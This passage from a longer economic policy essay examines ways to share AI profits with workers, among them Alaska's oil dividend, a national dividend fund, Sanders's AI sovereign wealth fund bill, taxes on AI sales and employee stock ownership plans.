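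Investment accounts for children would give today's adults no stake of their own. A 40-year-old receptionist has less time than a child for a deposit to grow, so any stake in AI profits would have to start paying out within a few years, as a fund that citizens own in common might.

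## Can workers be paid a share of AI profits?

The United States already has one fund that citizens own in common, but it is financed by oil money and covers only one state. A national fund for AI profits would need another source of money.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska's constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money worldwide. The fund received its first deposit in 1977. By February 2026 it had earned $114.5 billion, paid out $51.4 billion and was worth $86.3 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

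Alaska law sets the fund's annual withdrawal at 5% of its average value over five years (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026). The legislature then divides that sum between public services and an equal dividend for every eligible resident, including children. For 2025 it chose a dividend of $1,000 each for more than 600,000 people (Alaska Department of Revenue, *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount*, 2025). Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) puts the cost at $685.3 million, roughly a sixth of 5% of the fund's value.

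The size of the dividend depends at least as much on politics as on the fund. It was $1,702 in 2024, including $298 of one-off energy relief, according to Juneau Empire's *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. The governor proposed about $3,900 for 2025, but the dividend was $1,000, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports was the smallest in the state's history after inflation. In 2026 it was $1,200, including $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years. The 5% rule keeps them from draining the fund, but in practice they are free to cut the dividend.

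*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on the share of people with a job, despite the common worry that regular cash will make people stop working. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. The paper used the federal government's monthly household survey to compare Alaska after the first dividend in 1982 with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before the dividend.

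Jones and Marinescu think the cash probably led some people to work less, but that residents' spending in local shops and restaurants created enough jobs to roughly offset this. Employment held up better in businesses that sell locally than in those that sell to the rest of the country, as one would expect if that spending was supporting jobs.

A national fund might not get the same boost as Alaska's dividend, which brings in money from oil buyers and companies elsewhere. A fund that owned American companies would mostly move money between Americans. The Alaskan result also comes from payments of one or two thousand dollars. In the OpenResearch trial, which paid $12,000 a year, recipients were about four percentage points less likely to be in the labour force.

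### A dividend for every American adult

Paying 270 million adults $1,000 each a year costs $270 billion. If the fund pays out 4% of its value each year, it must hold $270 billion ÷ 0.04, or $6.75 trillion. That is 78 times the size of Alaska's fund and about a tenth of the value of all the shares American households own.

A fund that paid out 5% a year, as Alaska's does, would need only $5.4 trillion, but if its investments returned 5% a year after inflation, neither the fund nor its dividend would grow in real terms. With the same return, a fund that paid out 4% would grow by about 1% a year, and so would its dividend.

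An equal dividend narrows the ratio between two groups' incomes and leaves the dollar gap alone. The median Black household had an income of about $56,000 in 2024, and the median White household about $92,000. Give both households two adults and $1,000 for each adult:

- Before the dividend: $56,000 ÷ $92,000 = 60.9%
- After the dividend: $58,000 ÷ $94,000 = 61.7%

The gap is $36,000 in both cases. Raising the ratio to 75% would take a dividend of $26,000 per adult, which would require a fund of about $175 trillion. That is more than two and a half times the value of all the shares American households own, so a dividend of any realistic size would barely change the income gap between groups.

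The fund would do much more to narrow the gap in ownership. About one in eight American adults is Black, so with equal shares, Black adults would together hold roughly $840 billion of a $6.75 trillion fund. Based on their 2022 portion of company stock, Black families now own between $700 billion and $1 trillion of it, so the fund would roughly double their stake. Nobody could sell their part, though, so it would provide income but not savings they could draw on.

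Of the four policy tests, the dividend does best on reach. It goes to clerks at state universities, young people whom employers never hired, and families with no shares. It also goes to people who already own a lot, which is why it costs so much. It grows with profits if the fund holds company shares.

The dividend's weakness is that it would not rise when a worker loses a job. Morgan would get $1,000 in the year of the layoff, the same as in any other year, against a lost salary of $38,000. A poor family could also lose other help if a benefit office counted the dividend as income or savings. Alaska runs a separate programme to replace benefits that residents lose this way, and a national dividend would need one too.

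### Filling the fund with shares

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described one way to fill such a fund in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and private landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. At the essay's values of $50 trillion for companies and $30 trillion for land, the two levies would raise $2 trillion a year, or about $7,400 for each of today's adults.

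A company can pay a levy in shares without spending cash. If it has 975 million shares, it can issue 25 million new ones to the fund, which then owns 2.5% of the company. The other owners bear the cost, because each of their shares now represents slightly less of the company. If the company issues the fund new shares equal to 2.5% of the enlarged total every year, the fund owns 22% of the company after ten years and half of it after 28.

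Senator Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would require large AI companies to give 50% of their shares to a public fund at once. It covers companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres and computing, or advanced robotics. Smaller companies would have to do the same when their sales reached that threshold. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the fund would also get half of any new shares, including those issued to staff. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations.

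Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year, or $350 billion, would give every American, including children, more than $1,000 a year. The bill would also let the government spend the money on health care, education and housing, but payments of that size would leave nothing from the $350 billion for those uses.

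The next table shows what smaller stakes would pay, assuming a 4% payout to 270 million adults. It uses a constant value of $14 trillion for the companies covered by the bill, since half comes to $7 trillion. The first row uses an example from Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

| What the fund owns | Value | Yearly dividend per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of one company worth $3 trillion | $60 billion | $9 |
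| 5% of every company the bill covers | $700 billion | $104 |
| 22%, after ten years of a 2.5% levy | $3.1 trillion | about $460 |
| 50%, as in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $1,037 |

The 5% row is close to what OpenAI has discussed. In April 2026 the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI did not specify how the fund would be financed (Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*), and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The Next Web (2026) reported that by July the company was in talks about donating shares. Altman also wanted other leading AI companies to give 5%, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

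President Trump has also said he wants the public to own part of the leading AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the shares into Trump Accounts. Bessent's version would exclude all adults. The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

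Government stakes in companies are no longer unusual in the United States. The Trump administration has taken shares in more than a dozen, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026, mainly to reduce its reliance on foreign AI. None of these stakes pays citizens a dividend.

Anthropic is more cautious. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out what the government should do at three levels of unemployment. At about 5%, it suggests giving more people investment accounts and letting those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. It reserves public wealth funds, basic income and shared equity for "unprecedented" unemployment. The company also pledged $350 million for policy research and a fellowship programme, not for payments to the public.

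If governments wait for mass unemployment before acting, they could miss some of the harm, because the shortfall in AI-exposed jobs among young people hasn't shown up in the unemployment rate. Anthropic suggests that governments also watch wages, underemployment and the labour share, which would reveal more of the harm.

About seven in ten Americans in a June 2026 survey supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Fortune (2026). But Sanders had no official co-sponsors when he introduced the bill and does not expect it to pass, The Next Web (2026) reports. Like other unpassed bills, it will lapse in early January. If it became law, companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court, perhaps by arguing that it takes property without compensation.

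### Taxing AI sales instead

Governments could also tax what AI companies sell and pay the dividend in cash. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, to be "redistributed in some way". Raising $270 billion at 3% would take $9 trillion of AI sales a year, more than a quarter of American national output. A tax like this could fund help for people who lose jobs long before it could pay everyone $1,000.

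The House bill sponsored by Greg Casar would tax AI companies to create jobs, not to pay dividends. While unemployment is 5% or less, a company would owe 2% of the value of the AI tokens it sells or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment. Other politicians have suggested paying people cash. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was running for Congress, proposed an "AI Dividend" that would start only if AI displaced many workers (Wang, 2026, *NY Lawmaker Proposes AI Dividend Tax to Fund Direct Payments to Americans*). In South Korea, the presidential policy chief Kim Yong-beom suggested a "citizen dividend" from AI profits after the value of the country's chipmakers soared, according to a Chinese news article (鲍, *美国版“AI全民红利”？*).

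An advantage of a tax on sales over a share of profits is that loss-making companies pay it too. Sanders turned down a voluntary offer of 5% of OpenAI's profits, which would have been worth nothing at first because the company was losing money. But the revenue from a sales tax depends on prices. If the price per token halves while use doubles, the tax raises no more than before, even if the extra tokens have replaced many clerks.

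### Investment, and companies that leave

The usual objection is that investors will stop funding AI if the government takes a large part of it. Suppose an investor can put $100 million into a start-up that has an even chance of failing completely or making the stake worth $300 million. The stake is worth $150 million on average, so the investment is worthwhile. If a 50% levy applies as soon as the start-up succeeds, the average drops to $75 million and the investor decides not to invest.

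A levy on today's companies alone would not have this effect, since their owners have already invested. Sanders's bill also covers future companies, so the objection applies to it. Altman's yearly levy is milder but continues indefinitely. If the fund takes 2.5% of the company annually, a share that would have returned 10% a year returns about 7.25%.

Supporters reply that the levy takes no cash from the companies, so they have as much money for data centres as before. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, adds that the levy needs no taxpayers' money either. The levy does leave companies the cash they already have, but they still need new investors. A better option is to tax AI when someone buys it, as Brookings recommends. A tax on the final sale of an AI service does not deter a company from building the system the way a tax on the system itself does.

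The advice has a drawback for displaced workers. Taxes on consumption normally exempt what businesses buy, to avoid taxing the same product several times. The clinic bought the software that replaced Lee and Morgan as a business purchase, so the tax would reach it only through what the clinic's patients pay. A tax on all tokens would reach it directly but would discourage some useful investment.

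Losing some investment might also do little harm. The Congressional Research Service puts AI-related investment in the United States at close to $600 billion in 2026, and notes that canals, railways and the early internet all went through overbuilding followed by a crash.

Companies might also move abroad. Sanders's bill would still tax a company that moved if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders were the same, and Thomson Reuters describes similar rules for deciding when a foreign company counts as American. These rules would apply to an existing company that changed its address, but not to a new rival that started in London or Singapore.

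Taxes on use handle this better. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a surcharge on AI use that the buyer's country collects at the point of sale, so it makes little difference where the developer has its headquarters. Casar's bill addresses a related problem, that anyone can download some models and run them without buying tokens. A company running such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs. Proving that it did would be as hard as proving that AI caused a layoff. Defining the tax is a problem everywhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

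### Who controls the fund

A government that owns half of the AI industry has a reason to help the industry grow, even when it should be regulating it. Some critics suspect this is why AI companies like the idea. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, calls Sanders's plan "straight up confiscation of property" and warns that close ties between the state and AI companies could lead to mass surveillance.

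Sanders proposes a seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. When voting the public's shares, they would consider worker welfare, public safety and fair competition as well as the fund's finances. Those aims conflict. For example, if the commission stopped a company from automating a call centre, it would protect the agents' wages but reduce everyone's dividend.

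The alternative is a fund that collects the income and never votes. This gives politicians less to fight over, but it also gives up the influence Sanders wants. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. According to Fortune (2026), the proposals from OpenAI and the White House had not by June settled basic questions such as who would sit on the board and whether the fund would vote.

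Alaska's fund has survived half a century of state politics, which is good evidence against the fear that politicians would spend the capital. The dividend has fared worse because it competes with schools and hospitals for money every year, and the fund now supplies more than 60% of the state's unrestricted revenue. A national law would have to set the dividend as well as the annual withdrawal, or Congress could also cut the dividend to pay for other programs.

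### If share prices fall

The Sanders office responds to this worry by saying that the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. In one sense that is right, because the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But the dividend would shrink. If the $7 trillion fund lost half its value, a 5% payout would drop from about $1,000 a person to about $500, possibly during a recession.

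Paying 5% of the fund's average value over five years, as Alaska does, would make payouts fall more slowly. After four years at $7 trillion and one at $3.5 trillion, the average is $6.3 trillion and the payout is $315 billion, a cut of 10%. But that payout would be 9% of the fund's remaining value, which it couldn't keep paying for long.

Spreading the money across many industries would help more, and OpenAI's version would do that. A fund that received only AI shares would have to sell most of them to diversify, and selling trillions of dollars' worth would push down the price. Even without diversifying, it would probably have to sell some shares to raise cash, because many AI companies pay no dividends. Shares in companies that have not yet listed have no agreed market price.

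The levy would also lower the value of ordinary people's retirement accounts. The median Black family with a retirement account might have had up to $13,000 in the seven largest technology companies in 2025, so a 50% levy on those companies would cost it at most $6,500. Two adults getting $1,000 each a year would make that back in a little over three years. The median White family with an account could lose up to $16,500, which would take about eight years to make back. Families with no shares would gain from the first payment.

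### Owning part of the employer

Workers can also get a share of profits by owning part of the company they work for. The main American version is the employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a retirement plan that holds the employer's shares. Roughly 6,500 of these plans cover about 15 million members, including some former employees.

Suppose the owner of Lee and Morgan's clinic retires. A trust borrows $2 million, buys the clinic and holds the shares for the staff. The clinic pays off the loan from its earnings over ten years and deducts the payments from its taxable income. Each year, a tenth of the shares moves into employees' accounts, and employees don't give up any wages for them. Most plans divide the shares in proportion to pay. If the clinic's payroll is $1 million, a receptionist on $38,000 gets $7,600 of shares a year, valued at the purchase price, and a doctor on $200,000 gets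 $40,000.

Employees who own shares tend to be wealthier than those who don't. In 2017, Nancy Wiefek of the National Center for Employee Ownership, which promotes such ownership, compared American workers aged 28 to 34. Typical household wealth was 92% higher for employee-owners than for other workers. Among workers of colour, the gap was 79%. The owners also earned about a third more in wages, so some of the difference must come from better jobs rather than from the shares.

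These percentages do not suggest that ownership narrows the racial ratio. If workers of colour gain 79% while workers as a whole gain 92%, both groups have more but the ratio stays about the same. But Janet Boguslaw and Lisa Schur of Rutgers University, who interviewed lower-paid workers at employee-owned companies, found that wealth gaps by race and sex were narrower there, though they did not close. The gaps remain partly because shares are divided in proportion to pay, so a woman who earns 80% as much as a man gets 80% as many shares. A plan could instead give everyone the same number.

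Employee ownership does well at giving workers a share that grows with AI profits, and that share can include gains that a stake in OpenAI would not. If the clinic replaces $76,000 of salaries with software that costs $15,000, its owners save $61,000 a year, and under an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) those owners are the staff who remain.

As former employees, Lee and Morgan would keep the shares they had fully earned, but the law lets a company wait about five years before it starts paying someone who leaves before retirement, and then pay in instalments. The money could arrive long after the missed rent. People who leave in the first few years can lose some or all of their shares, and people who were never hired have none.

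Many workers whose jobs are exposed to AI could never join an employee stock plan at the companies that profit most from it, because they work for someone else. Examples are contractors who answer customers' calls for a technology company and clerks at a hospital that buys its software. State agencies have no stock to give their clerks. Requiring every AI company to share stock with its staff would mostly benefit engineers, who already get some.

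Workers who own shares in their employer can lose their job and savings together. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, thousands of its employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement money, which was in Enron stock. American law lets long-serving members of employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) move part of their account into other investments from the age of 55, so a 40-year-old would have to wait 15 years. Employee-owned companies do seem to lay off fewer people in ordinary times, which partly offsets the risk.

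AI makes that danger worse for the most exposed workers. According to the Congressional Research Service, automated coding has already cut revenue at some software companies and triggered a sell-off in their shares in 2026. A programmer at one of those companies could lose both their job and much of the value of their company shares because of AI.
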